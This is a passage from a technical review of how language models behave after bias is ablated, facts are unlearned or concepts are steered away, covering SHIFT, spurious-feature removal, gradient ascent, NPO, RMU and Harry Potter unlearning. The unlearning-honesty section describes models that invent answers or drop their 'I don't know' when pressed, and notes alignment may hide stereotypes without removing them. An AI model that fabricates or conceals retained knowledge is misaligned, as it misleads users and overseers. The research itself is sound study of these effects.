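Other researchers have found the gap between explicit and implicit bias, but not always the rise in implicit bias. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Llama 3.2 models on human preferences and tested them every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell, almost to zero in the larger model, while implicit bias stayed roughly level. The perspective article *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) likewise concludes that alignment reduces overt bias but does not appear to affect covert bias. The gap may not depend on alignment, since the base Llama model with 405 billion parameters that Zhao and colleagues tested had an explicit score of 0.03 and an implicit score of 0.72.

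Zhao and colleagues used names to test for racial bias, so their study can't show whether a model confuses race with colour. In each test, the model chose two names from a list of five typically White and five typically Black names, then matched one to a good word and the other to a bad word. Random choices would fit the stereotype 28% of the time, or 50% if the model always took one name from each group. Six leading models fit it in 27–46% of tests, so they showed no clear racial bias, much like the aligned Llama model when given names. But the same models followed stereotypes about disability in 49–91% of tests and about men's and women's jobs in 73–100%. If these models have an inhibitor, clearly indicating the group doesn't always trigger it.

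How researchers count refusals also affects the size of the gap. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven models for the AI security company Enkrypt AI and left refusals out of their bias scores. When asked to choose between two groups for a position or resource, the models refused 16.1% of the time and followed the stereotype in 98% of the answers they gave. When asked to complete sentences, a less obvious test of bias, they refused 9.7% of the time and followed the stereotype in 81.5% of their answers. Kumar and colleagues conclude that alignment hides stereotypes without removing them. But when the models did answer, they showed more bias in the explicit task of choosing between groups, the reverse of what Sun and colleagues found.

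### When a prompt names the group

The Llama result suggests that naming race should reduce bias, but naming a group has had different effects in other tasks. In the models that Oldenhof and colleagues tested, naming the language varieties and ethnic groups strengthened the link between street slang and migrant names. That link partly reflects who speaks the slang, so alignment training may suppress it less than a link between Black people and guilt.

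In the hiring experiments, where each profile stated the candidate's race, alignment made race matter more. Aligned models picked Black candidates about 8% more often than otherwise identical White ones, and across ten matched pairs of models, alignment had increased this advantage by 413%. In the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, Wang and colleagues found that alignment had barely changed race's contribution to the decision in the early layers but had increased it in the deeper ones. So alignment doesn't make models blind to race in general. This is consistent with the Llama findings, because a model can use race heavily when a prompt states it and still miss it when the wording is ambiguous.

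*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found a model that discarded evidence more often when it came from participants described as Black. In the study, OpenAI and Anthropic models guessed which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant reported the colour of a second chip, and the model rated the reliability of that report from 0 to 1, where 0.5 makes the report worthless. At its high reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave 0.5 to 46% of the participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. In its other ratings, it trusted the Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 against 0.81.

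This resembles a fallback in that the answer no longer depends on the report. But 0.5 was not the base rate, since 80% of the reports were true. The behaviour was also not universal, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never discarded a report.

The trigger seems to be particular words more than the concept of race. Luna mentioned identity in 65% of cases where it discarded a report from a "Black" participant. In Spanish, the OpenAI models never did so for "negro" but did in 70% of cases for "afrodescendiente". Telling Luna to treat the description as irrelevant backfired, and it then discarded 63–93% of reports from every group, including participants with no description.

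Restoring a concept can therefore cause harms that a stereotype test won't detect. A model that notices race more often might pair "black" with "guilty" less often, but it might also start ignoring what Black people tell it. Sun and colleagues checked their fine-tuned models for bias and missing answers, but didn't test whether the models gave equal weight to the same evidence from people of different races.

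## Removing gender cues and other shortcuts

Removing features can also work as intended. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learned to rely on gender. After they ablated the features unrelated to profession and retrained the last layer, its accuracy on an even mix of men and women rose from 61.9% to 93.1%.

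### SHIFT, step by step

Marks and colleagues call the method SHIFT. It has four steps:

1. Estimate which SAE features have the largest effect on the classifier's accuracy.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the last layer on the original data.

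They built one classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and one on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. The table gives percentages for a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Gender" is how often the classifier answers "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman, so 50% means no link between its answers and gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

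| | Pythia: job | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: job | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| After ablation | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| After retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |

Both classifiers switched to the intended cue, the job. Ablating the same number of random features changed almost nothing. The retraining data included only male professors and female nurses, so the classifiers could have gone back to using gender if the ablation had left enough information about it.

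Before retraining, though, the Gemma classifier probably favoured one profession. The published accuracies imply that it was right about 99% of the time for either male nurses or female professors, and only 50% of the time for the other group. Since it treated men and women almost alike by then, it was probably mistaking about half of one profession for the other. The test set was evenly split, so this was not a return to a base rate. Zeroing 43 features may simply have pushed all the scores in one direction while the cut-off between the two jobs, which retraining can move, stayed where it was.

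In step 2, Marks and colleagues used human judgement to keep the features that seemed relevant to the job. This is an important difference from the ablation that produced prior collapse, which removed high-attribution features regardless of what they represented.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, an online forum post, objects that the task is too easy. Ten of the 55 features ablated in Pythia come straight after the embedding layer, which turns each piece of text into numbers before the model relates the words to each other. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for all 55. An even simpler method, without an SAE, reached 93.7% by deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies, then training an ordinary classifier on an early layer.

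One reply to the post accepts this but argues in SHIFT's favour that the ablation could have left enough information for the classifier to relearn gender, and it didn't. The reply adds that SHIFT can reveal a misleading cue nobody had suspected, whereas deleting words requires knowing which words to delete.

The ease of the task also limits what it can show about fallback. Biographies contain many words like "nursing" and "Ph.D.", so the classifier had excellent cues to use instead. A model that loses most of its useful evidence might behave quite differently.

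### When a misleading cue carries useful information

Researchers knew before SHIFT that removing a cue could make a model less accurate. Khani and Liang (2020) proved in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that this can happen even when the cue adds no information to the other inputs. Their proof is for linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs. They use "feature" to mean an input, not a direction in a model's activity.

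Khani and Liang's smallest example can be restated with houses in place of symbols. A house's price is 2 × floor area + 2 × garden area, and its yearly maintenance bill, which has no effect on the price, is floor area + 1.5 × garden area. The training data consist of one house with a floor area of 1, no garden, a bill of 1 and a price of 2. Many sets of weights fit this house, and Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

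With the bill as an input, that means a weight of 1 on floor area and 1 on the bill, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Without the bill, floor area gets a weight of 2. The garden gets 0 in both cases, because the training house didn't have one.

A house with a floor area of 1 and a garden of 1 costs 4. Its bill is 2.5, so the first model predicts 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. The second predicts 2, the same as for a house with no garden. Removing the bill raises the error from 0.5 to 2.

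But suppose gardens are expensive to maintain, so the bill is floor area + 5 × garden area. The first model then predicts 1 + 6 = 7, and removing the bill cuts the error from 3 to 2. Both models price houses without gardens correctly. Removing a cue can therefore help one group, hurt another and leave a third unaffected, depending on how the cue relates to things the training data didn't cover.

The second model gives the same price with or without a garden because gardens were absent from its training data and their weight defaulted to zero. This resembles a fallback, but the model isn't defaulting to an average price. Both models could also adjust during training. Setting the bill to zero in the first model without retraining it would lower even the training house's price from 2 to 1.

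Khani and Liang found similar effects in real data. They trained classifiers on 1,000 celebrity photographs to detect lipstick, with and without an extra input for whether the person wore earrings. Removing that input lowered overall accuracy only from 83.5% to 82.5%. But accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people wearing both lipstick and earrings, and rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people wearing earrings but no lipstick.

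Removing identity terms from a toxic-comment detector lowered its accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" by 40 points and raised it on harmless ones containing the word by 19. As intended, the detector stopped treating the word as a sign of toxicity, but it then missed abuse it had caught because of that word. In both experiments, the classifiers relied on the rest of the input, with no sign that they gave every input the most common answer.

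The same mathematics shows how removing one misleading cue can make a model rely more on another. Suppose the houses also have an insurance bill, which is 1 for the training house. The smallest weights that fit the price are then 2/3 each on floor area, maintenance and insurance. Removing insurance raises the weights on floor area and maintenance to 1 each, so the model relies more on maintenance.

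### The Whac-A-Mole problem

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a similar problem in image classifiers and named it after the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever a player hits one. Each image in their UrbanCars dataset shows a city car, such as a sedan, or a country car, such as a truck, pasted onto a background beside another object. A city car usually appears in a setting such as an alley, next to an object such as a fire hydrant, while a country car might be on a forest road next to a cow. The background and the object each matched the car in 95% of training images, so both were misleading in only 0.25%.

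The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost when one or both cues were misleading, compared with images like those in training. A negative number is a gain.

| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Reweighted by background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Resampled by background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
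| Resampled by object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

The second to fourth methods correct for only one of the cues, and all of them made the classifier more vulnerable to the other. Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image, such as cars with swapped backgrounds, and another layer sets how much weight each one gets.

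The same thing happened with ordinary photographs, but the evidence is weaker. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, many training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to the test images raised a standard classifier's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. When the classifier was trained to rely less on texture, the gain was 36 points. The test set has only 50 carton images, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

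Li and colleagues conclude that mitigating one shortcut makes the model rely more on others. The last column of the table complicates this conclusion, because resampling by background roughly halved the loss on images where both cues were misleading, from 69.2 to 35.8 points.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this could happen without the model relying more on the second cue. Each cue adds to the score for the right answer or subtracts from it. Suppose the car itself counts for 1, the background for 2 and the object for 1.5. When only the object misleads, the score is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the model is right. Once the model ignores backgrounds, the score falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model is wrong. When both cues mislead, ignoring the background raises the score from 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5 to −0.5. The object counts for 1.5 throughout, and the model does worse in the first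 case only because it has lost a background that happened to support the right answer.

This fits the UrbanCars figures well. After resampling by background, the model lost about the same accuracy whether the background was right (36.4 points) or wrong (35.8), as expected if backgrounds no longer mattered. Alavi also tested the idea on photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds and watermarks. Training a model to ignore backgrounds lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. The object's weight in UrbanCars may also have risen, as in the insurance example, but either way the errors came from another specific cue and not from a base rate.

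A test for the original shortcut would miss these errors. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, not that it uses relevant evidence.

### A fallback to the majority class

In one of Alavi's experiments, the model did fall back on the base rate. To teach the model to ignore backgrounds and watermarks, Alavi trained it on edited images in which both varied at random. Alavi deliberately made some of the edits bad, replacing the bird with one of the other type but keeping the original label. When at least 20% of the edits were bad, the model answered with the more common type of bird.

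With 20% bad edits, the bird matches its label 80% of the time, so it provides evidence of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in log-odds. The rarer type made up 21% of the training images, so the common type starts with an advantage of ln(0.79/0.21) = 1.32. The two are equal at 21% bad edits, and beyond that the base rate outweighs anything in the picture.

This result meets all three conditions for a fallback. The answers stopped depending on the image, they moved to a majority known from the training labels, and accuracy on the rarer birds collapsed. But removing the shortcuts was not enough to cause the fallback, since the same training without bad edits gave 98.2% accuracy in the worst group.

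The experiment suggests that a model is likely to fall back on the base rate when the evidence left after removing features is weaker than the base rate. SHIFT left plenty of evidence about the job, but the education ablation removed features that accounted for most of the attribution in most layers.

### Single stereotype features

Removing one unit at a time usually has a much smaller effect. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, looked for neurons in GPT-2 Small that were more active on stereotyped sentences from StereoSet, a benchmark in which each sentence has a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless ending. D'Souza set the 300 highest-scoring neurons to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in the likelihood of the stereotyped ending.

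On average, the likelihood fell by 0.01–0.03%, and the largest fall in the table of results is 0.71%. Between 41% and 51% of the ablations made the stereotype more likely. When effects are this close to zero, about half of the ablations will do that by chance, so the result isn't good evidence that nearly half of these units were inhibitors.

Removing neurons in groups had little more effect. D'Souza trained a separate classifier to recognise stereotypes from the model's activity, and removing about 5% of the neurons it used cut its accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza zeroed the most important of these neurons in GPT-2 itself, the share of stereotyped endings it preferred fell only from 55.97% to 55.85%. D'Souza suggests that many other neurons carry the same information. With so little change in GPT-2's preferences, there was no meaningful shift to attribute to base rates.

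Removing SAE features has larger effects, but not in a consistent direction. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, studied versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with four sets of SAEs. They chose features that responded differently to a stereotyped answer and its alternative, such as "grandfather" and "grandson" in a question about who struggled with a phone. They removed these features one at a time and measured bias in English, Spanish and Dutch.

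Between 43% and 63% of ablations reduced bias, depending on the SAEs. For disability stereotypes, the average ablation increased bias with one set of Llama SAEs and reduced it with the Gemma set. Tumurchuluun and colleagues point out that a feature may support a counter-stereotype, which would make it an inhibitor.

SAE reconstruction error could also cause some of the changes. The ablation replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, minus one feature. If the baseline was the untouched model, every measured effect includes the effect of the reconstruction error.

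Between 6% and 18% of the features had similar effects across languages, and none had similar effects across social categories. A feature that reduces age bias may do nothing about gender bias, or make it worse. But "none" may be too strong, because the test divides the variation in a feature's effects by their average size, and a feature with small, noisy effects will usually fail it. A feature is also more likely to pass by luck with three languages than with a larger number of categories.

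The bias score compares the likelihoods of sentences, so it can't show whether the altered models moved to a base rate.

### Fixing neurons in the last layer

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Directional Bias Attribution*, reduced bias by intervening on many neurons at once, just before the model chooses its next word. They found the words that most skewed the model's guess about a person's group, such as "gentle" and "cheerleader" for gender. They then used integrated gradients to find the neurons most responsible for the skew, and set each one to the same constant value. In a second version, they worked in reverse, finding neurons that made the model choose different words for different groups.

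In Llama 3.1, the first version cut the preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet from 77.3% to 68.8%, where 50% is ideal. The model still chose a meaningful ending over a meaningless one every time. Fixing random neurons worked less well.

The check for meaningless endings is necessary because general damage to a model can look like fairness. In Llama 3.2, a rival method reduced the preference for gender stereotypes from 82.4% to 44.7%, which looks better than anything Lin and colleagues achieved, but it also reduced the preference for meaningful endings from 97.7% to 66.4%.

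In WinoBias, the model fills in a missing pronoun in a sentence about people's jobs. The second version reduced the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped pronouns from 25.3 points to 1.0 in Llama 3.1, and from 91.4 to 3.0 in Llama 3.2. But if the sentences include equal numbers of typically male and typically female jobs, a model that always wrote "he" would have a gap of zero, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the model is fair or has fallen back on the more common pronoun. Counting how often the model wrote "he" for each job would show which it is.

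The BBQ results are better evidence that the model was still using the text. The second version raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 54.5% to 74.5%, while accuracy on disambiguated questions fell only from 91.2% to 89.0%. A method that prompted the model to correct its own bias reached 87.7% on ambiguous questions but only 73.0% on disambiguated ones. Lin and colleagues' model abstained more often when the text gave no answer and mostly followed the text when it did, so it relied more on the intended cue on this benchmark.

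## Unlearned facts and the answers that replace them

The debiased classifiers usually had another cue to use, such as the word "nursing" in a biography. A model that has unlearned a fact often has no other cue, because a question like "Who is Harry Potter?" doesn't contain the answer. The model still has to write something, so unlearning is an obvious place to look for a fallback. Its answer depends largely on the unlearning method.

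### Four ways to make a model forget

| Method | What training rewards | What tends to replace the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and NPO | A low probability for the old answer | The runner-up, or strings of odd words |
| RMU | Random internal activity | Fluent inventions |
| Generic-answer training | What a model without the knowledge might write | Plausible substitutes |
| Refusal training | "I don't know" | Refusals, sometimes with the knowledge intact |

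Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It lowers the probability of the old answer without specifying a new one, so that probability shifts to the remaining answers. Suppose a model gives "Ron" 60%, "Hermione" 30% and "Tom" 10%. If training removes "Ron" and leaves the ratio of the other two unchanged, "Hermione" rises to 75%. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) raised this objection to gradient ascent in *Who's Harry Potter?*. The model would switch to its second choice, which needn't be a common answer overall.

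Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because each halving of the answer's probability raises the loss by the same amount. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) used it to remove facts about five invented authors. Accuracy fell by 47 percentage points on questions about other invented authors and by 51 on general knowledge. When they also trained the model on material it was supposed to keep, the drops shrank to 2 and 18 points.

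Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is meant to be gentler. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, write its loss as

(2/β) × ln(1 + r^β)

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original one, and β is a constant. With β = 1, the loss starts at 1.39 and is down to 0.19 by the time the answer is a tenth as likely as before, so there is little left to gain by pushing further. But without training on material to keep, NPO did about as much harm in Tan and colleagues' test as gradient ascent, costing 44 and 58 points.

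Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the model's internal activity by minimising ‖h − c·u‖², the squared distance between h, the activity that the unwanted text produces in a middle layer, and c·u, a random direction u scaled by c. The later layers then compute the answer from activity that carries little information about the question.

Refusal training is a simpler method in which engineers train the model on questions about the unwanted topic paired with replies such as "I don't know."

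### Training on generic answers

Eldan and Russinovich wanted Meta's Llama 2 to forget the Harry Potter books. They estimated what a model that had never read the books would write next, then trained Llama 2 to write that.

First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, until it brought up Harry Potter at the slightest hint. They then compared the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

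generic = baseline − α × ReLU(reinforced − baseline)

"Reinforced" is the copy with the extra training, α sets the strength of the correction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The formula lowers the score of any word the extra training made more likely and leaves the other scores unchanged.

Take the sentence "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw ___", with invented scores for three possible words and α = 2.

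| Next word | Baseline | Reinforced | Generic | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 6 | 8 | 6 − 2 × 2 = 2 | 84% | 9% |
| his | 4 | 4 | 4 | 11% | 67% |
| a | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4% | 24% |

Without the ReLU, "a" would get 3 + 2 = 5 and win, only because the reinforced model found it less likely.

The formula fails when extra training lowers the score of a word from the books. If the baseline slightly prefers "Ron" to "Hermione" and the reinforced model reverses the order, the formula lowers the score of "Hermione" and leaves "Ron" as the top prediction. Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 terms from the books with ordinary substitutes, such as "Jon" for "Harry" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the translated text through the original model and used its predictions as training targets for the untranslated text.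 In effect, Llama 2 learned to continue a sentence about Harry as it would have continued one about Jon.

The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour. The probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero, while the probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. Scores on seven general benchmarks changed by at most 2.3 points.

Eldan and Russinovich intended the fallback here. "The" is one of the most common words in English, and a model can write it without having learned who Harry Potter is. But the behaviour they targeted, recalling the books, became rarer, so this case doesn't meet the third condition for a fallback. It may not fully meet the second either, because the best reference would be the original model's predictions for an ordinary name, as in "Jon Parker studies", and the published probabilities cover only the Harry Potter sentence.

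Longer answers were less generic. In one sentence, the altered model gave Harry's best friends the generic names "Sarah and Emily". In another, which included his full name, they were "a talking cat and a dragon", so the model apparently still linked Harry Potter with fantasy. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) quotes the released model denying that J.K. Rowling wrote the series and saying "There is no book series called 'Harry Potter'". There is no particular reason to expect a model that was never trained on text about the books to deny that they exist. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also concludes that removing Harry Potter is harder than Eldan and Russinovich reported.

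### Honesty after unlearning

Gu and colleagues propose that an unlearned model should be honest, meaning that it loses the target knowledge, keeps its other knowledge, and consistently indicates what is missing. They count a model as dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the forgotten fact, invents a substitute, or answers "I don't know" and then changes its answer when asked again.

By this standard, training a model on generic answers is dishonest by design. Yoon and colleagues' standard, which compares the altered model with a retrained one, allows made-up answers. The first standard protects users from false answers, while the second protects whoever asked for the data to be removed.

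Gu and colleagues tested nine methods on Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B, using questions about hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark. In their example of fabrication, a model altered with RMU was asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, and made up a description. A model altered with NPO repeated meaningless tokens instead.

No fabrication rate is reported, but the refusal rate is a rough guide. The RMU model refused only 1.36% of questions, down slightly from 1.85% before unlearning, even though it had lost much of the knowledge it needed to answer them.

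To test consistency, they followed each refusal with "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and asked for a yes or no.

| Model | Refused at first | Still refused when asked again | Share of refusals that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |

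ReVa, Gu and colleagues' own method, trains the model so that questions on the forgotten topic produce internal activity like that recorded while it refused 20 other prompts. The 14% for RMU alone is uncertain because, with about 1,200 questions, it comes from roughly 16 refusals.

A "yes" to the follow-up question counts as standing by the refusal, so a model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score. Some of ReVa's advantage could come from a tendency to say yes. This tendency would show up if half the follow-up questions asked whether the model is sure that it *does* know the answer.

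The multiple-choice results come closest to a collapse in this study. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as option E, and models altered by gradient ascent or NPO chose it very often. But when they replaced that text with "I like the weather in California", the models chose option E about as often. When they shuffled the options, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the weather 17.65%, close to the 20% expected from a model that ignores the options' content.

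As in prior collapse, these answers depend less on the input and mostly fall on one option, E ("I don't know"). But they didn't move towards the original model's base rate. Before unlearning, the model chose E only 3.3% of the time. Gradient ascent probably made the model avoid options A to D, which left only E.

Refusals can also hide knowledge. One refusal-trained model often answered "I don't know" to open questions but did well on multiple-choice versions of them. Gu and colleagues conclude that it had learned to associate certain wording with refusing and had kept most of the facts.

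### Knowledge holes

Unlearning can also worsen a model's answers to questions it wasn't meant to affect. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) calls a valid question a knowledge hole if the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forgotten material wouldn't help anyone answer it.

They searched in two ways for questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. First, a language model wrote harmless questions using keywords from the forgotten texts. If a text explained how to mix the ingredients of a bomb, for example, the question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Second, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to find such questions. A third model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how many answers got the lowest grade, which usually meant they were incomplete or gibberish,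 along with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Method | Nearby questions | Searched-for questions | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with random replies | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPO | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

Before unlearning, none of the answers to nearby questions got the lowest grade, and at most 1% of the other answers did. The damage from unlearning barely showed in the general benchmark scores.

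Ko and colleagues kept the searched-for questions because the model had failed on them, so the figures for those questions don't estimate how often an ordinary user would run into a hole. The 98.7% is 74 questions out of 75. The nearby questions are a fairer sample because the researchers wrote them without looking at how the unlearned models answered, but they cover only topics close to the forgotten material.

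Ko and colleagues retrained one of the models on the questions it had failed, but this only partly repaired it. In one version, no answers to the nearby questions got the lowest grade any more, but 90% of the model's answers on the forbidden topics were harmful again. In another version, only 10% of those answers were harmful, but another search found new questions on which 65.5% of answers got the lowest grade.

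Most of this looks like general damage. A model that has fallen back on a base rate should still write a fluent sentence with a typical answer, such as a common date or a well-known city. A grader would probably give that more than 1 out of 10, so a fallback might not show up in these percentages.

### Suppressing French without removing it

Ablating a feature may not remove the knowledge associated with it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* describes removing a single French-specific SAE feature from Google's Gemma 3. The model largely stopped producing French but still understood it, and its MMLU performance held up. The paper concludes that the ablation changed what the model tends to write but left its knowledge intact, and suggests that other interventions, possibly including fine-tuning, may be similarly shallow.

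A model may still hold information after prior collapse, although the name suggests that the information has disappeared. When Gemma 2 lost its education features and called every teacher a "Bachelor", it may still have represented how teachers' jobs differ from other people's. The ablation might only have stopped those differences from affecting the answer.

If Gemma 3 can't write French, the obvious default is English. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, provide some indirect evidence for this in the 34-layer, 4-billion-parameter version of the model. They took the model's activity from a translation into English and copied it into a translation into another language, one layer at a time. Starting at layers 15–16, this switched most of the output to English. The effect didn't depend on which sentence the activity came from, and an average over many sentences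 worked too. The content of a particular sentence began to transfer at layer 17, and the choice of a specific language other than English was settled only around layer 24.

Qian and Scherrer infer that the model has an English default before it settles on another language. They also found that no set of SAE features reproduced the English signal, so removing a French feature would probably leave that signal in place. Falling back on English would be a return to a base rate, since English dominates the training text of most language models. But their experiment switched English on, so it did not test what happens when a French feature is removed. Counting the languages Gemma 3 writes in after that removal would settle whether it falls back on English, especially if some of the prompts asked for French in the middle of a Spanish conversation.

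Forgotten answers can also resurface when a model chooses its words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested models that had unlearned a set of news articles. They asked which number replaced bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. When the NPO model always wrote its most probable next word, it produced a fragment about debris, but at least one of 64 random samples contained the right answer, 669. A test based only on the most probable answer can therefore show a default even though the model can still produce the fact.

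However, a model retrained without the articles also produced 669 in at least one of its 64 samples, and 669 isn't difficult to guess after 666. One correct answer in 64 is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept a fact.

Measured recovery also depends on the scoring method. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compares two ways of scoring multiple-choice answers after a model is trained further to recover lost knowledge. Accuracy returned to its original level when the most probable letter was counted as the model's answer, but not when the option whose text had the highest average log-probability was counted instead. Some apparent forgetting and recovery may therefore reflect how the model uses letters more than whether it knows the facts.

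### Were the wrong answers the usual ones?

None of these studies compared the wrong answers with the usual answers to the same kind of question, and a fabricated answer isn't necessarily a common one. Tan and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to replace "physicist" with "artist" in "Einstein was a physicist". The model might then call Einstein a scientist, which is broader but still true, or a dancer, which is false and not a typical occupation. Only "scientist" resembles a fallback on a more general category.

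An answer can be called "generic" without being the one with the highest base rate. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), which uses an automated method to compare models before and after a change, describes one model's answers as "generic or incorrect" and gives the example of "cardinal" in place of "archbishop". The world has far fewer cardinals than archbishops, though the word "cardinal" may be more common in text.

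The best available reference is probably a model retrained without the unlearned facts. TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors that Tan and colleagues used, makes this practical, because engineers can train one model with an author's biography and another without it. The second model has to guess where the author was born, and its guesses show how a model answers when it never learned the fact. TOFU's "forget quality" score compares an unlearned model with this retrained one. But the score depends on the probability each model assigns to a given set of right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether the two models would write the same wrong answers.

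Other scores rate an unlearned model higher when its answers are further from the truth than those of a model that never learned the facts. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) measured how much a model's answers overlapped with the correct wording. A model retrained without the facts still scored 0.414 out of 1, probably because many answers repeat words from the question. Their combined score, which treats less overlap as better, was 0.655 for the retrained model and at least 0.800 for their own method.

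BLADE's training target also differs from a base rate. BLADE makes the model less certain of each word in the unwanted text, and stops once the uncertainty reaches a set fraction of its maximum. At the maximum, every word in the vocabulary would be equally likely. Base rates in language are very uneven, so such a model would write "the" far too rarely.

Most of these experiments targeted the recall of a fact, and recall usually fell, at least on the researchers' tests. The inventions, the habit of choosing option E and the knowledge holes were new faults. In the Gemma 2 education result, by contrast, the ablation increased the bias it was supposed to reduce.

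When engineers want a model to unlearn fabrication, a bad replacement answer could make the fabrication worse. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) trained coding models to stop recommending software packages that don't exist. Attackers can register such a name and fill the package with malicious code. Making one invented name less likely might only have led the model to produce another, so they also reinforced the names of real packages. They used a milder form of training to keep the surrounding code stable. Fabricated packages became 88% less common, and performance on coding benchmarks held up.

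Their method could still cause a less obvious fallback. It repeatedly trains a model on its own output, and they note that taking this too far makes models lose their rarer outputs first. A model might then recommend a popular package where a specialised one would be better. Every name would be real, so the fabrication rate would not reveal the problem. Comparing how often the model recommended each package before and after training would reveal it.

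## Steering a model away from a concept

Unlike unlearning, steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so engineers can vary its strength or switch it off. But subtracting a direction, like gradient ascent, pushes the model away from something without specifying what it should write instead.

### The arithmetic of subtraction

At the end of its calculation, a language model gives every word a score. It multiplies its activity h, number by number, with a list of numbers W for that word, then adds up the results. This sum, h·W, is large when the two lists point the same way. Subtracting a direction v with strength α changes the score to

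(h − αv)·W = h·W − α(v·W)

Here v·W is the word's alignment with the concept. Subtracting it lowers the scores of words with positive alignment, as intended, and doesn't change the scores of words with zero alignment. But it raises the scores of words with negative alignment.

Suppose a model has only three words, and engineers subtract a direction for academic publishing with a strength of 3. The numbers are invented.

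| Word | Alignment | Score before | Plain subtraction | Gated subtraction | Probability before | Plain | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| journal | 2 | 5 | 5 − 6 = −1 | −1 | 67% | under 1% | under 1% |
| the | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24% | 12% | 73% |
| problem | −1 | 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 | 9% | 88% | 27% |

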